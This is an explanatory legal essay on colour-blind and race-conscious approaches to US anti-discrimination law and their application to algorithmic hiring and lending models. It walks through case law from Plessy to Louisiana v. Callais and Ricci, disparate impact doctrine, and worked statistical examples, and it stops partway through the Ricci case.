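# Colour-blind and race-conscious approaches to anti-discrimination law, and their application to automated decisions

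## What the two approaches mean, and how a scoring model decides

Anti-discrimination law limits the grounds on which employers, lenders, schools and governments may treat people differently. On race, American lawmakers and judges have followed two broad approaches. Under the colour-blind approach, decision-makers may not treat people differently by race, whatever the purpose. Under a race-conscious approach, they may openly take race into account, and sometimes must, to detect or reduce racial inequality. The dispute is much older than computers, but it now extends to statistical models because many organisations use them to make decisions about people, or at least to do the first sift.

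Suppose an employer uses such a model to choose whom to interview. The model receives no information about anyone's race, yet it passes white applicants far more often than Black applicants. The legal question is whether the employer may, or must, change the model for that reason. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) discuss such an employer, which either retrains its model on reweighted data (some past records count more than others) or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller racial gap. They think an American court could now treat either change as racial discrimination, though they believe courts should not read the Constitution that way.

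*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) analyses 15 American lawsuits, complaints and regulatory actions over discriminatory algorithms. In one of them, *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that an automated screening tool discriminated against them because of their race, age or disability.

### Two ideas of equality

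The American argument starts from the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. *The Strange Career of Antisubordination* (Driver, 2024) explains that constitutional scholars find two ideas in the clause. Anti-classification, the idea behind the colour-blind rule, bars government from sorting people by race. Anti-subordination bars government from keeping a racial group in a lower position, and allows it to draw racial distinctions that undo such a position.

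Driver traces the modern theory of anti-subordination to *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause*, a 1976 article by the law professor Owen Fiss. Fiss argued that the clause prohibits state practices that worsen or perpetuate "the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group". Balkin and Siegel also credit Fiss with starting the tradition in *The American Civil Rights Tradition* (2003). In the passage Driver quotes, they say that equal citizenship is impossible in a deeply stratified society, and that the law should therefore reform the institutions that hold down historically oppressed groups. They describe this as the tradition's central claim.

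The two ideas often lead to the same result. School segregation sorted children by race and also marked Black children as inferior, so either idea supports *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregation. They lead to different results on affirmative action, meaning programmes that give members of disadvantaged groups some preference. Under anti-classification, the preference is wrong because it depends on race. Most anti-subordination scholars accept the preference because it treats nobody as inferior and works against an existing hierarchy.

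Fiss's later encyclopedia entry, *Racial Discrimination*, illustrates the difference with a hiring test. An employer might falsify the scores so that a white candidate beats a Black candidate who did better, or give a hard verbal test for manual work in the hope of screening out Black applicants. Both cases are easy because race is the real criterion, so a colour-blind rule is enough to condemn them. The case is hard when the job needs verbal skills and the employer tests them honestly, but more Black than white applicants fail.

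Under what Fiss calls the process view, the honest test is lawful because the law exists to keep race out of the selection, and an employer that has done so is not at fault. Any improvement in the position of Black people as a group is a welcome by-product. Under the effects view, the test is unlawful unless it serves some unusually pressing interest, because it affects Black applicants much as an open racial bar would. Supporters of this view respond to the point about fault by arguing that a court can order an employer to drop a test without blaming the employer for having used it. They add that continuing to use the test while fully aware of its consequences shows a certain moral indifference.

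The employer with the screening model is in roughly the position of Fiss's honest tester. A strict process theorist would tell it to leave the model alone and would object to a change meant to raise the number of Black applicants who pass, while an effects theorist would tell it to change the model. The law can also take a position between these two by permitting a race-conscious change without requiring it. Fiss reports that the argument for a duty to give preferences, which held that failing to give them is itself discrimination, never gained acceptance in American law, where the courts argued instead about whether preferences were permitted.

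A commitment to anti-subordination also doesn't settle whether a particular preference is good. Driver cites many judges and scholars who attacked affirmative action in anti-subordination terms, arguing that it brands its beneficiaries as less able. Justice William O. Douglas did so in 1974, before Fiss's article, and Justice Clarence Thomas has done so repeatedly. Derrick Bell, who was not a conservative, wrote in 1979 that affirmative action exposed minority applicants to suspicions of incompetence. Anyone who judges a measure by its effect on a group's standing has to find out what that effect is, and people who share the aim can disagree about it.

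### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Statutes and courts use two narrower concepts, which the Supreme Court set out in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about a fire department's promotion exams. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably than others because of race. The plaintiff has to prove discriminatory intent or motive.

Disparate impact means an unjustified unequal effect of a practice that does not mention race. The person who sues need not prove intent. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business. The employer then loses only if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller unequal effect.

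European law draws a similar distinction between direct discrimination, which corresponds to disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which corresponds to disparate impact (*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, 2025). The paper notes that a weakness of the ban on indirect discrimination is its lack of a clear-cut rule, so an organisation may struggle to tell in advance whether its system complies.

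Disparate treatment corresponds only roughly to anti-classification, and disparate impact only roughly to anti-subordination. An employer that picks a neutral-looking test in order to exclude Black applicants commits disparate treatment even if it never records anyone's race. A practice with a large unequal effect is lawful if the employer can justify it and no better alternative exists. According to Chien and colleagues, machine-learning researchers tend to equate disparate treatment with the use of a protected variable and disparate impact with any disproportionate outcome, which overlooks both points.

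The employer's two questions are hard because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute on employment discrimination, contains both prohibitions. It forbids an employer to let race be a motivating factor in any employment practice. It also makes an unjustified disparate impact unlawful, which can oblige an employer to change its practices. Under another clause, however, the statute does not require preferential treatment merely because a workforce is racially unbalanced. Public employers are also bound by the Constitution, under which courts apply a demanding test called strict scrutiny to racial classifications.

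Disparate impact faces political opposition. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, published guidance applying the concept to hiring algorithms, but that guidance has since been archived. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the federal government's long-standing approach to disparate impact unconstitutional. Zheliabovskii (2026) reports in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion does not change the statute and that workers can still sue under it.

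### Inside a scoring model

A scoring model is a formula that uses facts about a person to estimate how likely some outcome is. The facts are called inputs, and for a job applicant they might include years of experience, qualifications and a test result. The estimate is a number called the score. Developers build the formula from records of past cases in which they know both the inputs and the outcome. The recorded outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted or whether a new employee got a good review after a year, is called the label.

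One of the simplest formulas in wide use, logistic regression, looks like this:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ))

Each x is an input, each w is a weight, b is a constant, and the result always lies between 0 and 1. Training means choosing b and the weights so that the scores for people in past records come as close as possible to their labels, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. Larger models have far more complicated formulas but are trained in much the same way. To turn scores into decisions, the employer also has to pick a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes from no to yes.

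The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. An invented example shows why it matters. Suppose the model's only input is whether the applicant has worked in the same trade before. Whatever their race, 70% of people with that experience do well in the job, and 30% of people without it do. The model therefore gives scores of 0.70 and 0.30, and the employer sets the cut-off at 0.50. Of 1,000 white applicants, 600 have the experience, compared with 350 of 1,000 Black applicants.

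| | White applicants | Black applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would do well in the job (base rate) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) |
| Pass the cut-off | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |
| Would do well, among those who pass | 420 of 600 (70%) | 245 of 350 (70%) |
| Fail the cut-off, among those who would do well | 120 of 540 (22%) | 195 of 440 (44%) |

A gap of 10 percentage points in base rates has become a gap of 25 points in pass rates, because the cut-off turns a probability into a yes or a no. Whether the model looks fair depends on which row you read. In each group, 70% of those who pass would do well, so a pass means the same thing for both, but the model rejects capable Black applicants at twice the rate of capable white ones. Banks and colleagues point out that a model that satisfies one such measure of fairness typically cannot satisfy another. They expect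 courts to face several competing disparities in a single case, with little in existing doctrine to help weigh them.

The formula does not use race, and adding it would change no score, because experience predicts success equally well in both groups. Removing experience would close the gap in pass rates, but the employer would then be choosing people at random, and only 49% of those chosen would do well.

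That loss of accuracy is so large because the example has only one input. With hundreds of inputs, developers can often build several models of nearly equal accuracy whose racial gaps differ, and one of those may be a less discriminatory alternative. The evidence is mixed on how much accuracy developers must give up to narrow the gap. Banks and colleagues expect accuracy and equality to conflict more often as models improve, but they also cite a study by Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani of public-policy applications, which found that the trade-off could be negligible in practice.

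All of these figures rely on the label being accurate. If the label is a supervisor's rating, and supervisors underrate Black employees, the recorded base rate for Black employees will be too low and the trained model will reproduce the error. Checking the model's accuracy against the same ratings will not reveal it.

### Where race can enter

Race can enter such a system at five places:

- As an input. A race-aware model receives race when it scores a person, and a race-blind model does not.
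- Through a proxy, a variable that carries information about race and can stand in for it. Banks and colleagues describe a lender whose race-blind model predicts default from where people shop, where they bank and which census tract they live in. Segregation, unequal inheritance and unequal access to credit have shaped all of these, so the racial pattern survives the removal of race.
- In a group-specific cut-off. The employer keeps one model and sets a different pass mark for each group, which Title VII expressly forbids for employment tests.
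- In training or model choice. Developers can use racial data to reweight past records or to pick among finished models, and then put into service a model that never receives race. This is the training-only use of race.
- In testing. Nobody can compare the pass rates of Black and white applicants without knowing, or estimating, who is Black and who is white. Chien and colleagues list missing information of this kind among the main practical obstacles in discrimination cases.

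These places differ in whether any person considers race, and Banks and colleagues base their legal argument on that difference. They distinguish three things: a system producing racially unequal outcomes, a system doing so by relying on proxies, and a person taking the inequality into account in order to reduce it, for instance by choosing one model over another. A human decision-maker considers race only in the third case.

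As long as the employer leaves its screening model alone, nobody has intended a racial result or classified anyone by race, so a colour-blind rule does not apply. Once the employer retrains the model to narrow the racial gap, a person has acted with race in mind, and the rule may apply. Only disparate impact law reaches the employer that does nothing. This result is odd, though someone who holds Fiss's process view need not find it so. On that view, an applicant who loses an interview because the employer changed its model for racial reasons has a complaint that an applicant who scores low on a model built without racial motives does not have.

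In practice, the model's work is harder to separate from the human's. An employer can choose a proxy on purpose, as Fiss's employer did with the verbal test for manual work. A human has then considered race, even though the model looks neutral. An employer that only compares pass rates by race has also looked at race, but has not yet changed anyone's chances. If the law treated that comparison as suspect too, the employer could hardly find out that it had a gap to justify or repair.

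## How American courts apply the colour-blind rule

American courts allow some official uses of race, and they decide which by asking four questions in order. The first is whether the law binds the decision-maker. The second is whether the decision-maker classified people by race or acted for a racial purpose. If so, the courts ask whether there was a compelling interest and whether the use of race was narrowly tailored to it. These last two questions make up strict scrutiny, which governments usually fail.

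### Whom the rules bind

The Fourteenth Amendment binds the states, including their cities, public universities and police forces. The Supreme Court reads the Fifth Amendment as putting the same limits on the federal government. Neither amendment binds private companies, so a legal challenge to a private bank or employer that sorts people by race has to rely on a statute.

Three statutes matter most. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers any programme that receives federal money, including those of most private universities. Title VII covers public and private employers with at least 15 employees. Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens. It covers employers of any size and applies to loans, private schooling and business deals as well as jobs. But a plaintiff under Section 1981 must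 prove intentional discrimination and, since a 2020 ruling, that the result would have been different but for race.

If an institution takes federal money, courts treat a breach of the Equal Protection Clause as a breach of Title VI too. The 2023 ruling on university admissions applied to Harvard for this reason, although Banks and colleagues point out that no party had asked the justices to reconsider the link. Under Title VII, however, the Court let a private employer reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), because the skilled trades had long excluded them. The later constitutional cases did not overrule *Weber*, though its reasoning is hard to reconcile with them.

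In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Title VII does not require majority-group plaintiffs to prove more than minority-group plaintiffs. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that a state agency had passed her over for promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation, giving both jobs to gay colleagues. Some appeals courts had required majority-group plaintiffs to show extra "background circumstances", meaning evidence that the employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. The Court rejected that requirement because the statute protects individuals and makes no distinction between majority and minority groups. The holding also covers race, so a white applicant who alleges that an employer changed its screening model to help Black applicants has to prove no more than a Black applicant who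 alleges bias in the other direction.

### What counts as a use of race

Courts apply strict scrutiny when an admissions officer gives weight to an applicant's recorded race, because doing so classifies the applicant by race. They also apply it when a legislature adopts a neutral-looking rule for a racial purpose, but not when a neutral rule merely has unequal effects.

The leading case is *Washington v. Davis* (1976). The police department in Washington, D.C., gave recruits a test of verbal ability, which Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that the gap could serve as evidence of a discriminatory purpose but could not replace proof of one. It ruled this way partly because many tax, welfare and licensing laws burden poor people more than rich people, and therefore burden Black people more on average, and the justices did not want to put all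 of those laws in doubt.

Three years later, in a case about a hiring preference for veterans that mostly benefited men, the Court said that a rule has a discriminatory purpose only if legislators chose it because of its harm to a group, and that knowing about the harm is not enough.

Criteria that correlate with race get the same treatment. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), a prosecutor removed Spanish-speaking Latino jurors because he doubted they would accept the official interpreter's version of the testimony. Four justices accepted this as a race-neutral reason, even though it might exclude Latinos disproportionately. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, agreeing with the result, wrote that such a reason is not racial, "no matter how closely tied or significantly correlated to race". Banks and colleagues conclude from this that a model that in effect reconstructs race from proxies would probably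 not count as classifying anyone by race.

A state agency that used a model without race as an input would face strict scrutiny only if somebody had chosen the model for its racial effect. If the agency added race as an input to correct an error in the scores, a court would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny.

### One test for hostile and benign classifications

In American law the phrase "colour-blind" goes back to Justice John Marshall Harlan's lone dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896). The Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. Harlan wrote that the Constitution "is color-blind, and neither knows nor tolerates classes among citizens". He was attacking a law that subordinated Black people, and the case did not require him to decide whether a government could classify people by race to help them.

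The Court first addressed that question at length in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978). The medical school at Davis had set aside 16 of its 100 places for members of minority groups. Four justices would have struck the scheme down under Title VI without reaching the Constitution. Four others would have upheld it under a more lenient test, because its purpose was to remedy disadvantage. Justice Lewis Powell, whose vote decided the case, argued that all racial classifications required strict scrutiny, whichever group they favoured. He rejected discrimination in society at large as a justification but accepted the educational benefits of a diverse student body. He found that the quota was not narrowly tailored to that goal, because a university could pursue diversity by treating race as one factor among many.

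Powell had no majority for strict scrutiny of benign programmes, but in *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989) a majority applied it to those run by states and cities. Richmond, Virginia, required its main building contractors to subcontract at least 30% of the value of each contract to minority-owned firms. The city pointed out that about half its residents were Black, while minority firms had received 0.67% of its main contracts. The justices thought this comparison proved little because it counted residents rather than qualified minority firms. The decision also narrowed the interests that can justify such programmes, allowing a government to remedy discrimination that it can identify but not discrimination in general.

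*Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995) extended the same test to the federal government. Federal agencies paid contractors extra for hiring disadvantaged subcontractors, and presumed that minority owners were disadvantaged. The Court overruled its decision of five years earlier, which had applied a more lenient test to preferences approved by Congress, but insisted that a government could still sometimes satisfy strict scrutiny. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), a majority adopted Powell's view of diversity and held that a law school's admissions policy satisfied strict scrutiny. On the same day, the Court struck down a points system in *Gratz v. Bollinger*.

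In *Parents Involved* (2007) the Court struck down plans in Seattle and Louisville that used race in assigning some pupils, to keep each school near the racial mix of the whole district. Neither district was then under a duty to undo its own segregation, so neither could justify its plan as a remedy. The plans also moved so few pupils that the majority doubted whether using race was necessary, as tailoring requires. Chief Justice John Roberts added that the way to stop racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race, but only four justices, including him, supported that part of his opinion. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who cast the fifth vote against the plans, thought that schools could still pursue integration without sorting individual pupils by race, for example by choosing where to build.

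*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended most race-conscious university admissions. Harvard and the University of North Carolina argued that diversity helped them train future leaders and expose students to different views. Roberts, now writing for a majority, answered that no court could measure whether they had achieved these aims or tell when they should stop using race. He also found the racial categories too crude, since "Asian" covers people from both South and East Asia. Because places are limited, a preference for some applicants counted against others. In effect, diversity can no longer justify a university's use of race, though the justices did not decide the question for military academies. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, so long as the university judges their character or abilities and does not reward race itself.

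In the Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), Justice Samuel Alito wrote that only two interests had justified race-based government action. One was preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot, and the other was remedying specific past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. A government that claims the second interest must identify the discrimination and the extent of the injury, and it needs a strong basis in evidence that its remedy is necessary. Under these requirements, a public agency could not defend a race-aware model by pointing to unequal schooling or inherited wealth. It might have an argument if its own unlawful decisions had corrupted the records it used to train the model.

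Even when the interest is legitimate, judges require the measure to be narrowly tailored. They consider whether race-neutral alternatives would have worked, whether the racial categories fit the purpose, how much the measure burdens other people, and when it will end.

### Race-blind maps as a benchmark

The colour-blind rule has been especially difficult to apply to electoral maps, because a federal statute appeared to require what the Constitution forbids. States redraw their congressional districts after each census. Since 1982, Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act has prohibited maps that leave minority voters with less opportunity than others to elect candidates of their choice. A mapmaker can reduce that opportunity by splitting a minority community among several districts, so that it loses in all of them, or by packing it into one.

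A state that draws a majority-Black district to comply with Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act may be sued for racial gerrymandering under the Equal Protection Clause. To trigger strict scrutiny, challengers must show that race was the predominant consideration, whereas in most settings any role for race is enough.

For 40 years courts decided Section 2 cases under *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986). Plaintiffs had to show that the minority group was large and compact enough to be a majority in a reasonably shaped district, that its members voted alike, and that the white majority usually voted as a bloc to defeat the minority group's candidates. A court then weighed all the circumstances, including the state's history of discrimination. Plaintiffs submitted their own maps to show that another majority-Black district was possible.

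Alabama tried to change this in the Supreme Court's *Allen v. Milligan* (2023). It proposed having a computer draw millions of maps that follow ordinary criteria, such as equal populations and compact districts, without considering race. An analyst would count the majority-Black districts in each map and find the average or median. If the state's own map had about as many, Alabama argued, it could not have abridged anyone's vote on account of race. The state's best evidence came from two of the plaintiffs' experts, Moon Duchin, who had generated 2 million maps without racial data for an academic article, and Kosuke Imai, who had generated 30,000. None of these maps contained two majority-Black districts, and Alabama's map, with one out of seven, was similar.

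The justices rejected the proposal by five votes to four. Roberts's main reason was that liability under Section 2 depended on a map's effects, so a map drawn without considering race could still violate it. He also faulted the simulations because Duchin's used 2010 census data and both experts had left out some of the state's own criteria, such as keeping communities of interest together. Duchin testified that, with the right census data, her algorithms had found thousands of plans with two majority-Black districts.

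Roberts thought the benchmark would have been flawed even with better data, because someone has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts, and different choices change the average. The scientific literature has dozens of competing measures of compactness alone. Two million maps is also a tiny sample of the possible maps of Alabama, which number at least in the trillions of trillions. The point about criteria also applies to race-blind scoring models, whose developers choose the inputs and the label.

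Roberts also wrote that mapmakers may be aware of race so long as it does not predominate, and that the case law did not support the idea that they must be blind to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Allen v. Milligan* records that Justice Brett Kavanaugh did not join that part, which left it with four votes. Kavanaugh thought simulations might help show whether a state had discriminated on purpose. He also left open whether states could keep drawing districts by race indefinitely. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, cited Harlan and contrasted the "colorblind" Constitution with what he called a consciously segregated system of districts.

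### *Louisiana v. Callais*

Three years later the dissenters' side prevailed. Louisiana has six congressional seats, and about a third of its people are Black, but its 2022 map had one majority-Black district. After a federal judge held that the map probably violated Section 2, the state drew a second majority-Black district because it expected the judge to impose one otherwise.

The plaintiffs in that first suit had suggested a district joining Baton Rouge and Lafayette to Black communities in the north-east. That would have put Julia Letlow, a Republican incumbent, in a mainly Democratic district. The legislature instead drew the new district about 250 miles from Baton Rouge to Shreveport, in the north-west. A group of non-Black voters then sued, and a three-judge court ruled that the district was a racial gerrymander.

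On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court agreed, by six votes to three. Alito, writing for the majority, first held that strict scrutiny applied because Louisiana had set out to make the district more than half Black, which was a racial goal. For over 30 years the Court had assumed, without deciding, that compliance with the Voting Rights Act was a compelling interest. Alito held that compliance with Section 2, properly read, could be one. On his reading, Section 2 had never required the second district, so the state had no compelling interest and lost.

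That reading starts from the Fifteenth Amendment, which Section 2 enforces and which bars only intentional discrimination in voting. Congress, Alito reasoned, cannot enforce a right by changing what the right is, so it cannot ban unequal effects alone. He therefore limited liability to cases where the evidence supports a strong inference that the state meant to give minority voters less opportunity because of their race. He kept the *Gingles* framework in name but changed what plaintiffs must show:

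- They may not use race as a criterion in drawing their own maps. Those maps must also achieve all the state's lawful goals as well as the state's map does, including partisan targets and the protection of chosen incumbents.
- They must show bloc voting by race that loyalty to a party does not explain.
- When courts weigh the circumstances, they must concentrate on present-day intentional discrimination. Older discrimination and its lingering social effects count for much less.

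Party matters so much because the Court held in 2019 that federal judges cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. Alito argued that where most Black voters are Democrats, a litigant can easily present a partisan complaint as a racial one. He also thought that software had made the new burden fair, because plaintiffs can now use it to find a map that meets all the state's goals with a better racial balance, if one exists.

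He defended race-blind maps by arguing that a state could not lawfully have drawn a district that is possible only if the mapmaker uses race, so a map containing one is no evidence that the state did wrong by failing to draw it. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting for three justices, called the requirement incoherent because plaintiffs submit a map to show that another majority-minority district is possible, and nobody can do that without considering race. She relied on passages from 2023 that had only four votes, though Roberts had made a similar point in a footnote that Kavanaugh did join.

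Kagan also complained that Alito never explained what it means to "use" race. In one of his examples, Alito seems to allow racial data for checking a map, if not for drawing it. If a state's districting algorithm yields many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state has no legitimate reason for rejecting them all, Alito would infer a racial motive. Someone has to count voters by race in the finished maps to notice that pattern. It is less clear whether plaintiffs may generate thousands of race-blind maps and then submit the one with the most majority-Black districts.

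Kagan's main objection was that the majority had turned a ban on unequal effects back into a ban on bad intent. Congress had rewritten Section 2 in 1982 to reverse a decision that required proof of intent. She imagined a round county, 90% Black and heavily Democratic, in the middle of a state that is otherwise 90% white and heavily Republican. The legislature cuts the county into six slices and attaches each one to a white district, so Black voters can no longer elect the candidates they prefer. If the state says it wanted six Republican seats, the plaintiffs' claim fails at the outset, because their map must also produce six Republican seats and no map with a majority-Black district can do that. In her view, controlling for party also defeats the claim, because racially polarised voters express their preferences through party. In Louisiana, as few as 12% of white voters would support the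 candidates Black voters preferred.

Alito denied that plaintiffs must prove intent and that he had overruled the 2023 decision. In that case, he wrote, Alabama had not defended its map on partisan grounds, and nobody had asked whether compliance with Section 2 was a compelling interest. Both points are accurate, but Kagan is more convincing on how far the law moved. Alito defined a minority voter's opportunity as whatever results when a state applies its permissible criteria. That baseline is race-blind, as was Alabama's average of millions of maps, which he did not adopt.

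Justice Kagan predicted the largest fall in minority representation since the era after Reconstruction. Justice Alito thought that if intentional discrimination was now hard to find, that was cause for celebration. Banks and colleagues note that the decision does not change the text of Title VII or the Fair Housing Act, though the Justice Department soon applied the decision's reasoning to employment.

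### "Our colorblind Constitution"

After losing in 2023, Alabama enacted another map with one majority-Black district. Following an 11-day trial, a three-judge court found that this map violated Section 2 and that the legislature had also discriminated on purpose. For the 2024 election the court imposed a map whose maker, according to Justice Sonia Sotomayor, had not considered race at all. Within weeks of *Callais*, the justices set aside the three-judge court's ruling, and on 26 May 2026 that court blocked the state's map again.

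In *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), an unsigned order of 2 June, the Supreme Court suspended the new ruling while Alabama appealed. The majority thought the state would probably win because the lower court had not presumed that the legislature acted in good faith, and because the plaintiffs' map did not keep the Gulf Coast together as well as the state's did. In 2023 the justices had dismissed the same point about the Gulf Coast, because the plaintiffs' maps kept a different community together and courts did not have to decide which map was better. Under *Callais*, however, a plaintiff whose map falls short on one of the state's lawful criteria loses.

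Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that *Callais* had not changed the test for intentional discrimination under the Fourteenth Amendment. The lower court had found that Alabama wrote criteria that made it mathematically impossible to draw a second district where Black voters could elect their preferred candidate. She saw little sign of a partisan motive, since the state's criteria did not mention party. Martin and Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court reinstates Republican-favored Alabama congressional districts*, reported that the order gave Alabama six Republican-leaning districts and one Democratic-leaning district for the 2026 elections, replacing a map with five safe Republican seats.

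In the order's first sentence, the majority described *Callais* as resolving a tension between vote-dilution claims and "our colorblind Constitution". Banks and colleagues identify this as the first time a majority of the Court had used the phrase with approval, 130 years after Harlan's dissent. The phrase had no legal effect in the order, which was an emergency ruling on which map to use during an appeal. In *Callais* itself, only Thomas's concurrence invoked a colour-blind Constitution. Alito wrote instead that the Constitution "almost never" permits a government to discriminate by race, which leaves room for the exceptions that strict scrutiny allows.

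## How liability for unequal effects works, and its conflict with the colour-blind rule

The applicants in *Washington v. Davis* lost because they could not prove that the police department had a discriminatory purpose. Under Title VII, a plaintiff can win without proving such a purpose, because an employer must be able to justify a practice that has an unequal racial effect. This disparate impact liability gives employers a reason to pay attention to race, but the colour-blind rule discourages them from acting on what they find.

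### The three-step test

Congress set out the current test in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The plaintiff must first identify a particular employment practice and prove that it causes a racial disparity. An imbalance in the workforce is not enough, since many other things could have caused it. However, if the plaintiff shows that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter a good deal for statistical models, since one with hundreds of interacting inputs might well qualify.

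The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Employers usually do this with a validation study, which can compare test scores with later job performance, show that the test samples the actual work, or show that it measures a trait the job requires. Developers of scoring models already do something like the first when they check predictions against past records, but that check is unreliable if the label, meaning the recorded outcome the model predicts, is a poor measure of performance.

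If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. A winning plaintiff can get back pay and an order to change the practice. Congress reserved compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII does not specify how large a disparity has to be to count as a disparate impact. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An employer divides each group's pass rate by the highest group's pass rate, and the agencies generally treat a result below four-fifths as evidence of a disparate impact.

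Suppose 100 of 200 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants pass a test. The pass rates are 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.6, so the test fails the rule. Ten more Black applicants would have to pass for the ratio to reach 0.8. The invented screening model described earlier, which passed 60% of white and 35% of Black applicants, has a ratio of 0.58.

The ratio does not reflect how many people applied, so courts also ask how likely it is that chance produced the gap. They often measure the gap in standard deviations, and tend to regard more than two or three as too large to attribute to chance.

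| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 100 of 200 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| A small employer | 10 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| A very large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.9 | 7.1 |

The small employer would have satisfied the rule with one more pass. The large employer satisfies it comfortably, yet its gap of 500 people is almost certainly not due to chance. The agencies anticipated both problems in their guidelines, under which a smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small.

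An employer also cannot defend unequal pass rates at an early stage of hiring by pointing to a balanced final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still allowed Black candidates who had failed the exam to challenge it, because Title VII protects individuals. The same rule applies to an employer that uses a model for the first sift, even if its final list of recruits is balanced.

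### From *Griggs* to *Inclusive Communities*

The disparate impact doctrine began with a case about a Duke Power station in North Carolina. The company employed Black workers only in the station's labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. It already required a high-school diploma for most of the better jobs. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new recruits to those jobs to pass two general aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had been hired before these requirements and did not meet them were doing the work satisfactorily.

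In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company, although the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent behind its diploma and test requirements. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation". The company lost because it could not show that either requirement had much to do with job performance. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel now questions the finding of no intent in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), pointing to the company's segregated jobs and the date the tests began.

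A more conservative majority narrowed the doctrine in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At an Alaskan salmon company, the unskilled cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and the workers in better-paid jobs were mostly white. The majority thought this comparison proved little because it left out how many qualified nonwhite people were available for the better jobs. It feared that employers would protect themselves with quotas if raw imbalances were enough to bring a case. It therefore required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice responsible for the imbalance. It also held that an employer only had to produce evidence of a business justification, which the plaintiff then had to disprove.

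In the 1991 Act, Congress shifted the burden of proving the justification back to employers and put disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. It kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a specific practice, except where the parts of a decision-making process cannot be separated. The Act does not define business necessity, but its statement of purpose refers courts to the concept as the Supreme Court used it in *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*. This left the standard largely unsettled, because Burger's opinion in *Griggs* referred both to "business necessity" and to a less demanding "manifest relationship" to the job.

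*Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) extended disparate impact to the Fair Housing Act, by five votes to four. A Dallas charity complained that the state gave too many tax credits for low-income housing in mainly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. Justice Anthony Kennedy accepted the theory but added safeguards: plaintiffs had to meet a "robust causality requirement", and defendants had to be allowed to explain the valid interests behind their policies. He warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions because defendants might adopt quotas. He also wrote that a housing authority's awareness of race does not in itself invalidate its efforts, so long as its tools are race-neutral. When the case went back to the trial court, the charity lost because it had not proved causation, as the safeguards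 required.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

An employer that tries to remove a racial gap in results may face a claim from the people who were doing well. This happened in New Haven, Connecticut, which held written and oral exams in 2003 to choose new fire lieutenants and captains. The city had hired a consultant to design the exams around the officers' work.

| | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
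| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Both exams failed the four-fifths rule. The city also had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers, which made the disparity in promotions even larger. All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. Of the nine eligible for captain, seven were white and two were Hispanic. After heated public hearings, the city's civil service board split evenly on whether to certify the results, so they were not certified. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed sued for disparate treatment. The city replied that it had been trying to avoid a disparate impact suit.

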